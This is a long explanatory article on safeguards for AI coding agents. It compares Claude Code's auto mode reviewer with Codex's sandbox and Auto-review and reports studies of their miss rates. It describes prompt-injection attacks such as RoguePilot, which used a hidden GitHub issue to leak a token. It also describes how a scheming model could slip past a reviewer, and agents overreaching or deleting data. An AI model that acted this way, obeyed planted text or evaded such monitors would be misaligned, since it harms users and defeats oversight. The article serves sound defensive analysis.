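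In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized it. For example, when a user wrote "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

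The 17% miss rate describes single mistakes, so it also understates the risk from an agent that keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that made three dangerous attempts in a row would succeed at least once 43% of the time, before the limit of three consecutive blocks could take effect. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a reviewer that blocks one version of an action will often block the next, but repeated attempts still raise the risk.

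False positives build up over a session in a similar way. At 0.4% per call, a session with 26 reviewed calls has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. The payroll company Gusto reports that about 10% of its sessions include a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. False positives alone could produce that figure. If one call in a thousand is dangerous, the reviewer would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones in 10,000 calls. That is still worthwhile if a wrongful block only forces a retry, but the number of blocks is a poor measure of how much harm the reviewer prevents.

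### Testers against the reviewer

The August study directly compared the reviewer with people. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

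The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

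The testers caught only six, or about 5%, of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed. The two checks together would have stopped 943 commands, just six more than the reviewer alone. The testers tended to miss the same commands as the reviewer, so a distracted person is a poor backup for a model.

Testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like fatigue, but unless the vendor randomized when the dangerous command would appear, the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

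Fatigue during the session cannot be the main explanation for the result, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their own work. Others may have had no reason to care, since wiping a disposable test environment wouldn't affect their own files and a paid tester wants to finish the job. Developers working on their own projects would probably catch more, because they know which folders matter and have to repair any damage themselves, but they would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did to match the reviewer.

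People did much better in a different setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people who did not work in software to each supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions, went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. Nearly all of them let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but 27 of 34 refused to let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

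Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants saw only 18 prompts and should have refused more than a third of them, so they had good reason to pay attention. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command in a long run of good ones. The bad actions also differed, since an unrequested phone call is not comparable to a dangerous command. Together, the studies suggest that the rate at which people catch bad actions depends heavily on how many prompts they see and what the prompts tell them, so the two results are not rival estimates of a single rate.

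In a second group, a model screened the actions and referred the suspicious ones to the participant. It flagged all seven overreaching actions, but participants still approved 46% of them. This supports Anthropic's decision to have auto mode send a refusal back to the agent first and ask the user only if the agent cannot find another way. A tired user then has fewer chances to overrule a correct decision.

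### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm, with 7 for harm such as deleting rows from a production database, and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

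These were real projects with real consequences, which the tester study lacked. But nobody randomly assigned users to a mode. Anthropic advised users to review high-stakes changes by hand. People who followed that advice would have used manual approval for the riskiest work, so manual mode would have more serious accidents even if both checks were equally good. Some people in manual mode had also written broad allow rules, so the commands that did the damage may never have produced a prompt. On the other hand, auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives an agent more opportunities to do harm and would make auto mode look worse.

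The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and six serious accidents. If the systems flagged 100 of the manual sessions and 250 of the auto mode sessions, the percentages would be 6% and 2.4%, although the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions or the share it flagged in each mode. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it cannot show how much safer, or that the reviewer is the reason.

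### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was evaluating its own product and had an interest in a favorable result, since the August post also promotes auto mode as a way to leave its models running for hours. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which makes the result more credible, but Anthropic chose the design and the comparison. The programmer Simon Willison responded on his blog the next day. He agreed that auto mode was better than constant prompts but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, which a firm commissioned by Anthropic had tested.

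An independent test of the reviewer on other tasks gave far worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous infrastructure tasks, where the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not. Auto mode as a whole let through 81.0% of the dangerous actions. Among the 160 actions the reviewer examined, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

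Ji and colleagues stress that this workload is very different from Anthropic's, so the results don't contradict the 17%. They tested auto mode within days of its announcement, and Anthropic has changed it since. But the tasks test the weakness that Anthropic found in the reviewer's misses, which is deciding how far a user's permission extends, and real requests are often vague. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks. The reviewer missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

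So the reviewer's miss rate varies between tests at least as much as people's does. Auto mode is very probably an improvement for a user who would otherwise bypass the checks or approve everything, because even a mediocre reviewer catches more than no review. Neither the tester study nor the data from flagged sessions shows whether auto mode is better than an attentive developer who sees a handful of prompts a day.

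### High-stakes changes

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who manually approve every action carefully. In August it still recommended that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its documentation also warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. *How we contain Claude across products* adds that no check of this kind will catch everything, and that sandboxes and restricted access should limit the damage when it fails.

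The advice to review by hand makes sense if the person has only a few decisions to make, even though the company giving it had just reported that people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Claude Code lets users stay in auto mode and add rules that require a prompt before particular commands, such as `git push`. A developer could then approve two or three important actions a day and leave the rest to the reviewer, which is close to what *Oversight Has a Capacity* proposes. The prompts could also show whether an action can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests, so that people can save their attention for actions that can't be.

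Such a rule only returns the decision to a person, who may still approve too readily. In Yan's experiment, a third group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action before the simulated day began. They could allow an action, forbid it or ask to be consulted, and they asked to be consulted in 114 of 140 cases. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them, more than either of the other groups. Claude Code's rules also match a command as written, so if the agent uses a variant the developer didn't list, the reviewer still decides.

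## Codex: a sandbox with a reviewer at its boundary

Claude Code's auto mode sends most shell commands to a reviewer, which must predict each command's effects from its text. OpenAI's Codex runs most commands without review, inside a sandbox that limits the damage regardless of what the command does. Codex calls a reviewer only when the agent asks to do something the sandbox forbids.

### What the sandbox permits

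By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the machine but can write only in its workspace, which is the folder where the user started it plus temporary folders such as `/tmp`. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists folders inside the workspace that the agent still cannot change, including `.git` and the `.codex` and `.agents` folders, which configure the agent. Protecting `.git` could have saved the history lost in the September accident, as long as the live project was the workspace.

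The agent's commands also have no network access unless the user turns it on. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen explains that malicious code could otherwise send data from the machine to the internet. The risk is greater because the agent can read so much, including any private keys in the user's home folder. For web searches, Codex uses an OpenAI-maintained index instead of live pages. This reduces exposure to planted instructions, though OpenAI still tells users to distrust the results.

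These limits apply to every program that a command starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives Git, package managers and test runners as examples. Nobody has to read a project's build file to know that `make clean` cannot delete anything outside the workspace, though it can still delete unsaved work inside it.

Network limits can also stop an attack that a reviewer judging intentions would miss. In a controlled exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to send cloud credentials to an outside server. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. A reviewer that checks whether the user asked for an action would have had little reason to object, because the user had typed the request. Anthropic concluded that only network controls and limits on which files the agent can read would have stopped the attack. On a developer's own machine,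 Codex restricts network access by default but leaves most files readable. The cloud version also removes stored secrets before the agent starts work.

### Process-level sandboxing and its friction

Claude Code's sandbox has nearly the same limits. Anthropic reported in an engineering post that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, but didn't explain there how it measured the reduction.

Although a sandbox makes it safer to skip permission prompts, sandboxed commands in Claude Code still go through the usual permission checks unless the user chooses a mode that can run them without asking, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. The sandbox also covers only shell commands, so the agent's own file-editing tools and tools from other providers run outside it.

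Both products use process-level sandboxing, in which the operating system restricts a command and any processes it starts while they work on the developer's real files. Wiesen considered and rejected a disposable virtual machine for Windows, partly because Codex needs the user's actual project and tools. Process-level sandboxing starts quickly and needs no second copy of the project, but each operating system requires a different implementation.

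The sandbox works immediately on a Mac. On Linux, OpenAI asks users to install a package called bubblewrap, and some versions of Ubuntu also need an extra security profile. The sandbox may not work inside a Docker container, in which case OpenAI suggests making the container the boundary and switching off the sandbox inside it.

Windows took the most work. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had no sandbox and had to choose between approving nearly every command, even reads, and giving the agent full access. The first prototype controlled file writes well, but its network block worked only if programs followed certain settings. Wiesen writes that it "wasn't designed to hold up to adversarial code", and some harmless programs would have ignored the settings too. Such a block might stop many accidents, but a hijacked or subversive agent could get past it.

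The team therefore accepted that setting up the sandbox would require an administrator's approval. The redesign, which InfoQ (2026) described in June, runs the agent's commands under separate Windows accounts, and a firewall blocks network access for one of them. Codex still offers the older version as a setting, so a developer without administrator rights can have some protection.

### A reviewer for the exceptions

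The agent might be able to repair auth.ts, the example from earlier, without leaving the sandbox. It can read the files, edit them and run the tests without asking anyone. But if the tests need a package that isn't installed, the agent has to download it, and the sandbox blocks the connection. Codex can then ask to run the command outside the sandbox. By default, that request goes to the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's own employees had responded to these requests by writing a rule that allows every command beginning with `python`. One person's settings always allowed a command that launches a second copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals. A broad rule in Codex not only removes the prompt but also lets matching commands run outside the sandbox.

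Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends the requests to a separate agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox doesn't change. The reviewer handles commands that need to run outside the sandbox, blocked network connections, edits to files elsewhere on the machine, and visits to new websites in the agent's browser. It also handles calls to outside tools that need approval, often because the tool's own description says that it changes or deletes something. In those cases, the check depends on the description being accurate.

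The reviewer receives the proposed action and a shortened record of the session, including the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their output. It does not see the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing information without changing anything, but rarely does.

OpenAI's reviewer therefore has more context than Anthropic's original one, which received neither the agent's messages nor the tool output. But it is also more exposed to planted text and to the agent's framing.

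The reviewer weighs the risk of an action against how clearly the user authorized it. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. A high-risk action needs enough authorization from the user and must not match a rule that forbids it. The reviewer refuses critical-risk actions outright. If the review crashes or runs out of time, the action doesn't run.

After a refusal, Codex tells the agent the reason and instructs it to find a substantially safer method or ask the user, and not to seek the same result through a workaround. Three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. Codex is stricter here than Claude Code, whose unattended sessions now continue after repeated blocks. A user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override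 that kind of refusal.

### Ten thousand actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| Stage | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer denied | 7 |
| Denied, and the agent continued by a safer method | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

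All 720 requests would have interrupted somebody under manual approval, but only three did with Auto-review. OpenAI rounds this 240-fold reduction to roughly 200. The other 9,280 actions needed no approval because of the sandbox. OpenAI cautions that the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox's configuration.

OpenAI's figure of 92.8% is the share of all actions that stayed inside the sandbox, while Anthropic's 84% is based on a count of prompts. Many of the actions OpenAI counted would never have caused a prompt in any product, so the higher figure doesn't show that its sandbox is better.

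The snapshot measures friction but reveals little about safety, including whether any of the seven denied actions was dangerous. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a separate sample of requests that OpenAI employees had approved by hand. If those requests were all safe, the same rate would produce six or seven denials in 720 safe requests, so all seven denials could have been false alarms. Some could equally have been correct, since people also approve dangerous commands.

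A false alarm does the user little harm if the agent finds another way, as it did in four of the seven cases. The reviewer makes extra model calls, which count towards the user's usage, and adds some delay. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting, although it found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and at understanding what the user wanted.

### What the detection rates measure

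OpenAI built synthetic cases to measure safety because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 99.3% of the prompt-injection cases and 90.3% of the overeager cases, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations.

The second figure covers only injections that try to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI also included destructive deletions and data tampering, detection fell from 99.3% to 90.2%. OpenAI says the reviewer mostly let the extra cases through because they weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed. That may well be right, but it means the test set included cases that its makers didn't think were worth blocking, and the true detection rate depends on which cases are considered serious enough to block.

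OpenAI also reports that the reviewer scored 96.1% on the hard version of the MonitoringBench test. The reviewer succeeded on a run if it would have rejected any action in it. This is easier than rejecting the harmful action itself, because rejecting a harmless earlier step would also count.

Synthetic cases let developers test a reviewer on disasters without waiting for them to happen, and rerun the same cases after each change to see whether the reviewer has improved. A reviewer that failed on obvious synthetic leaks would not be ready. But the cases cover only what their makers thought of, and real accidents are often stranger. For example, few people would have invented a database comparison that empties the live database. OpenAI also doesn't publish the number of cases, so readers can't calculate how much of each figure is due to chance.

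The rates also don't measure how often dangerous actions occur in ordinary work, and they cover only actions that reach the reviewer. If an agent deletes a day's unsaved work inside the workspace, the reviewer receives no request, so the deletion isn't counted in the rates. The detection rate could therefore be 90.3% at the boundary but much lower across all the harm an agent does.

For hijacks, the larger problem is that fixed test cases don't adapt as an attacker can. Anthropic reports that planted instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt them. That test measured the agent's model, not a reviewer, but a reviewer with a 0.7% miss rate would probably also fail more often against such an attacker. OpenAI's human and automated testers misled Auto-review into approving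 commands. The company is working on those cases and does not expect a system of this kind ever to offer firm guarantees.

### Reviewing at the boundary or reviewing most commands

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review differ mainly in which actions they check. The table compares auto mode, without Claude Code's optional sandbox, to Codex with its default sandbox, when no allow rule applies.

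| Action | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit an ordinary project file | No review | No review |
| Run the project's tests | Review | No review, sandbox limits apply |
| Delete project files with a shell command | Review | No review, but `.git` stays intact |
| Download and install a package | Review | Review |
| Change a file elsewhere on the machine | Review | Review |

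Codex needs far fewer reviews than Claude Code, so it has fewer opportunities for false alarms. It also handles misleading commands better when the harm lies outside the workspace. If an innocent-looking script tries to delete another project, Codex's sandbox has the operating system block the deletion, whereas Claude Code's reviewer must predict it.

Inside the workspace, Claude Code's approach has the advantage because its reviewer could catch a command that would delete the user's unsaved work, while Codex would run it. A developer who commits often would lose little. OpenAI recommends frequent commits for this reason, and Codex suggests starting in read-only mode when a folder has no version control.

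Neither reviewer would examine the forged-key edit that Bouras and colleagues describe, because it changes an ordinary file in the project.

The PocketOS case shows the boundary check at its best. Codex would have let the agent read the file with the Railway token, but deleting the volume required network access, so under the default settings the request would have gone to the user or to a reviewer whose policy covers both hunting for credentials and destructive actions. If the user had already allowed network access to Railway, this check would not have protected them.

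Every such exception moves the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI advises users who see too many routine requests to widen the sandbox slightly, with an extra folder or a precise rule for one test command, rather than make the reviewer more lenient. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) shows some of the company's own settings. Administrators forbid full access, block certain websites, and require approval for unfamiliar ones. But the sample settings also let the agent write to the whole `~/development` folder. For anyone who keeps all their projects there, this avoids many requests but exposes every project to a mistake made in one of them.

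Opening the network to a trusted site can be just as consequential. In one case that an outside party reported to Anthropic, hidden instructions led an agent to send a user's files to an attacker through a domain the network rules allowed. Anthropic now treats approving a domain as allowing everything a program can do there, including uploading to someone else's account.

### A model that hides its intentions

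Trębacz and colleagues warn readers not to treat Auto-review as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. They say the model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

Both follow from the design. The reviewer judges one request at a time, using a record that the agent partly wrote. An overeager agent tends to reveal itself by openly making requests that look excessive. A scheming model could wait until an ordinary task justified the request. It would also know where the boundary lies, because Codex provides that information at the start. Codex stops the turn after repeated refusals, which makes trial and error harder, but a model that waits may never need to make a suspicious request.

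The sandbox is more reliable under the control stance, because the operating system blocks a forbidden write or connection regardless of what led the model to attempt it. Its weakness is that something outside it can make exceptions. Anthropic makes this point about Claude Code, where an outside process decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injection or a tired user's click can let a command run unsandboxed. In Codex, auto-review moves most of these decisions from the user to a model, which can be misled. A developer can close this route by keeping the sandbox on and setting Codex never to ask for approval, but the agent then fails at any job that needs more access.

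Even a sandbox without exceptions produces code that people will use outside it. A subversive model could write a subtle flaw into that code, which the user would then merge and deploy. OpenAI's answer is to add other layers. Trębacz and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning, which Auto-review doesn't see. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an earlier post by some of the same researchers (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), argues for automated review of the code itself, on the grounds that nobody can assume the system that wrote it is trustworthy.

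OpenAI has kept this layered approach as its agents have become more independent. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, November 2026) describes the current limits on files and networks across macOS, Linux and Windows. Bolin calls training and alignment the foundation of OpenAI's approach and presents the sandbox as an additional protection. To run persistent agents, which keep working between requests, OpenAI combines the sandbox and Auto-review with separate agent identities and activity records. The longer such an agent runs unattended, the more unreviewed work it does inside the sandbox.

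## RoguePilot: a GitHub issue hijacks a coding agent

Coding agents read a lot of text written by strangers, including bug reports. On GitHub, a website where many programmers store and discuss their code, a bug report or feature request is called an issue, and anyone with an account can open one on a public project. In February 2026, the cloud security company Orca described an attack it named RoguePilot, in which an outsider uses the text of an issue to take control of GitHub's Copilot agent and, through it, the whole repository.

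### From an issue to a takeover

Codespaces, GitHub's cloud development environment, lets a developer start work from an issue. GitHub sets up a workspace containing the project's code, and at the time of the attack, Copilot automatically received the issue's description as its first prompt. An attacker could put instructions for Copilot in a part of the description that GitHub doesn't display. The developer would see an ordinary request, such as adding a dark mode, and opening a workspace from it would pass the hidden instructions to Copilot.

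Copilot could read and write the project's files and run commands. The workspace also held a token that GitHub creates automatically, usually with permission to read and change the repository. A guardrail was meant to keep Copilot's file tools inside the project folder, but Orca found a way around it. The attack then sent the token out through an editor feature that makes web requests automatically. An attacker with the token could change code that other people download and run, which is why Orca calls RoguePilot a supply-chain attack. Orca's report describes a demonstration and mentions no real victims.

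Orca told GitHub about the flaw before publishing, and says GitHub responded promptly and worked with it on a fix. The Hacker News (2026) and SecurityWeek's *GitHub Issues Abused in Copilot Attack Leading to Repository Takeover* report a patch, but neither explains what GitHub changed, so it is unclear whether Copilot still receives issue text automatically.

Orca recommends that companies stop prompting agents automatically with text from issues, restrict automatic web requests, keep file tools from reaching outside the workspace, and give tokens narrower permissions and shorter lifetimes. Any one of the first three measures would probably have stopped this version of the attack.

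Other companies' coding agents had similar problems. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* covers research from the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 on flaws that allowed outsiders to run code or steal credentials. All three companies released mitigations. Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed what its Gemini CLI agent trusts when it runs unattended.

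### Why a model can take data for an instruction

Older software had a similar problem. Suppose a shop's website searches its database for whatever name a visitor types. If the website pastes that text into a database command, the visitor can type a command of their own and the database may run it. This is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. Programmers reliably prevent it by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

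In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models do not separate commands from data. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts what comes next. David C calls models "inherently confusable" and thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

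AI companies label the parts of the sequence, for example as the user's words or a tool's output, and train models to give some labels more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these labels internally. They put passages of ordinary web text under several labels each and trained a simple classifier to recognize the label from the model's internal activity. Because the text was the same under each label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect.

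They then gave the models text whose style didn't match its label. Text phrased like a user's request mostly registered as the user's words, even when it was labelled as tool output. This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

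On this account, a model can resist an attack in two ways. It can recognize that the text came from a web page and so has no authority, a defense that would work whatever the wording. It can also recognize a familiar kind of attack, such as a request for a password file, but this may fail when the attacker tries something new. Ye and colleagues think current models rely mostly on the second. The classifier needs access to a model's internal activity, so researchers can't easily use it to check closed models such as Claude, and newer models may be better at recognizing where text came from.

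Better separation of instructions from data would not solve everything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can cause harm even if the agent follows no instructions in it, for instance by supplying a false value that the agent then uses in a tool call. Coding agents have an additional difficulty because an issue often describes the task itself, so an agent that ignored every instruction in it could not fix the bug.

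*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested this situation by giving malicious issues to Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code. Overall, 66.5% of the issues got past every guardrail, and 79.2% did so in Codex Desktop. None of the refusals came from the protections in the agents' own software.

### Attacks on real projects

Researchers have demonstrated many such attacks, but outsiders seem to attempt them rarely. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, proposed code changes and comments for hidden text addressed to AI. They found 2,281 examples, of which 43 were attacks, or about one attack per 3.3 million items. These figures undercount all injection on GitHub because the search left out instructions in plain view and relied partly on an incomplete archive.

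The few attackers prepared well. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, such as one that sorts new issues. Nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up in the project's configuration. Nineteen attacks tried to steal secrets, sixteen tried to make the agent do unrelated work for the attacker, and eight tried to forge its verdict, for example by telling it that somebody had already approved the issue. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, but stealing a working token does the same damage even when it is done as a test.

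One attack shows why data is hard to separate from instructions. A small game bot on the chat service Discord turned its users' feature requests into GitHub issues, which a coding agent implemented. One user asked for a new command that would also secretly award them a million points, and asked the agent not to mention that part during review. The agent was supposed to follow users' requests, so recognizing this text as a user's request would not have stopped the attack.

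Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. When they first removed hidden comments from the text, none of the attacks worked. This defence is easy to apply, but an attacker could still write the instructions in plain view.

Removing hidden comments also disrupts projects that use them to coordinate their own agents. Two thirds of the hidden messages to AI were for this purpose. The researchers found 1,519 such messages in 178 projects, about 35 for every attack. In one project, an agent posts a hidden note claiming an issue, waits eight seconds and checks whether another agent claimed it first. The projects' own members and leads wrote 94% of the coordination messages, so a project could keep most of its messages by removing hidden comments only from outsiders' posts.

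Using a model to pick out the attacks would be more selective, but the census shows that when attacks are rare, most of the items such a filter flags can be false alarms. After the researchers had discarded text copied from project templates, their classifier labelled 1,019 items as attacks, and only 32 of them were. There were just seven false alarms per million items scanned, but they outnumbered the correct labels by about 31 to one. The classifier put the other 11 attacks in a milder category. It was given little beyond each item's title and hidden text, and a filter with more context might do better.

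### Removing one element of the trifecta

Filters reduce the number of attacks that reach an agent, but an attacker can keep rewording an attack. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) is suspicious of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because in web security that is "very much a failing grade". He proposes limiting data theft without having to detect the attack. An agent is in danger of leaking data when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside, so he argues that users should never combine all three.

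RoguePilot had all three elements. The token was the private data, the issue was the untrusted content, and the editor's automatic web request was the means of sending the token out.

Removing the private data would have meant starting the workspace with no token, or with one that had few permissions. A read-only token for a public project would have been almost useless to a thief. But the agent could not have saved its work to the repository, so the developer would have had to do that with a separate login. For other credentials, such as keys to cloud services, Willison recommends test accounts with strict spending limits. The agent can still run the software, though somebody has to set up and maintain the accounts. In a private project, the confidential data includes the code itself, which the agent has to read to do its work.

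Removing the untrusted content is harder. GitHub could let Copilot see only the text a developer selects, which would take a few clicks, but a developer who wants the bug fixed will probably select the issue. A project could let its agents read only issues from trusted members. That may be a minor restriction for a company's internal tools, but an open-source project depends on bug reports from strangers, and an agent that sorts incoming issues has to read them. Documentation, web pages and third-party packages can also carry planted text, so an agent limited to trusted sources would lose access to much of what programmers look up every day.

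The agent's ability to send data out is "by far the easiest leg to restrict", Willison writes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, because an agent without it can still do most of its work. If the editor's automatic web requests had been turned off, developers would have lost some help with checking certain files. The code editor Cursor had already turned the same feature off by default after an earlier report by the same researcher. A general network block, like the one in Codex's sandbox, limits the agent more, since it can't install packages or read current documentation.

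OpenAI added a related option, Lockdown Mode, to ChatGPT in June 2026. It limits outgoing requests that could carry sensitive data, but planted instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" because it gives up some functions, and recommended it for people at higher risk. Willison approves of the design because its limits don't depend on another model's judgement. He also infers that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

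All of this concerns theft, but a hijacked agent can also delete files, approve a bad change or insert a forged key without sending any private data out. Of the 43 attacks in the GitHub census, 24 had an aim other than stealing secrets. To defend against those, a developer has to limit what the agent can change.

### The Trajectory Labs test

Some recent models resist planted instructions much better than Willison's argument might suggest. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each and kept them secret from Anthropic. An attack counted as a success if the agent did something that would have irreversibly harmed a real user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

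| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, permission checks off (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% |

With 720 attempts for each setup, the two Codex figures correspond to 42 and 137 successes. Auto-review therefore reduced the number of successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two thirds, from 137 to 42. The test can't show a comparable benefit from auto mode, Claude Code's action reviewer, because the Claude models almost never fell for the attacks without it. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

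The attacks reached the agents through a browser tool that Trajectory Labs built and used for both products. The tool lacked the protections in the companies' own browser extensions, and Anthropic says the results measure the underlying models more than the full products. The Codex sandbox limits shell commands, so it would have done little to restrict actions in this browser. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published, which might score differently.

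Trajectory Labs optimized its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that does not appear in the results. Anthropic presents this as fair because none of the tested models faced attacks tuned to it. But a real attacker can tune an attack to the current product, and adaptive attacks on Opus 4.7 itself succeeded far more often than single attempts. In NIST guidance, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation likewise says that tests of agent hijacking need to adapt.

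The number of attempts also makes the result of zero successes look more precise than it is, because ten runs of one scenario are more alike than runs of ten different scenarios. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, that result would still be compatible with about 4% of those attacks working.

*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes a working attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August. The attack is consistent with the Trajectory Labs result, which measured whether agents obeyed instructions planted in content. Willison later agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection, since the agent never followed malicious instructions and the harm came from a misleading environment. A model could ignore every planted instruction and still be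 vulnerable to a misleading environment. Rehberger could also look for a weakness that a fixed set of scenarios had missed.

Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with a restricted network and no access to personal folders or credentials. Most developers will never attract an attacker like him, and for them the Trajectory Labs result is good news. A project with millions of users or valuable credentials has more reason to follow his advice.

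### Separate permissions for each agent

David C quotes a rule for limiting the damage, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose information it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's issue could then do only what the stranger could do. The rule would prevent a single agent from doing most useful work, because the agent has to read the issue and then change the code. If several agents share the job, the one that reads risky text can have fewer permissions than the one that edits the code.

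CapScope, the system by Bouras and colleagues, fixes a list of permissions before a job starts and gives each agent only part of the list. The harness stores these permissions outside the model's context, so nothing an agent reads or writes can change them directly. When an agent makes a tool call, the harness checks only whether that agent has permission, without trying to work out whether the call came from planted text.

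Each permission is a pair, Cap[*e*, *φ*]. The effect *e* is reading, writing or running a command, and *φ* is a condition on the details of the call, such as "the file is inside `src/`". The harness allows a call if the agent holds a permission with the same effect and the call meets that permission's condition. When one agent delegates to another, the new agent can receive Cap[*e*, *φ*′] only if the job's list contains some Cap[*e*, *φ*] such that every call meeting *φ*′ also meets *φ*. Delegation can therefore narrow permission to write anywhere in `src/` to a single file there, but it can't widen it.

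In the hijacked version of the failing-test job, one agent runs the tests and another edits the code. The tampered test prints its notice about a new signing key, and the first agent reads it and tries to put the attacker's key into the source code. The harness blocks the edit because that agent may read and run tests but may not write anything. The agent can still report the notice to the coordinating agent. The editing agent can still write, so it can fix the real bug. A single permission list for the whole job couldn't prevent this attack, because it would have to allow source code edits for the repair.

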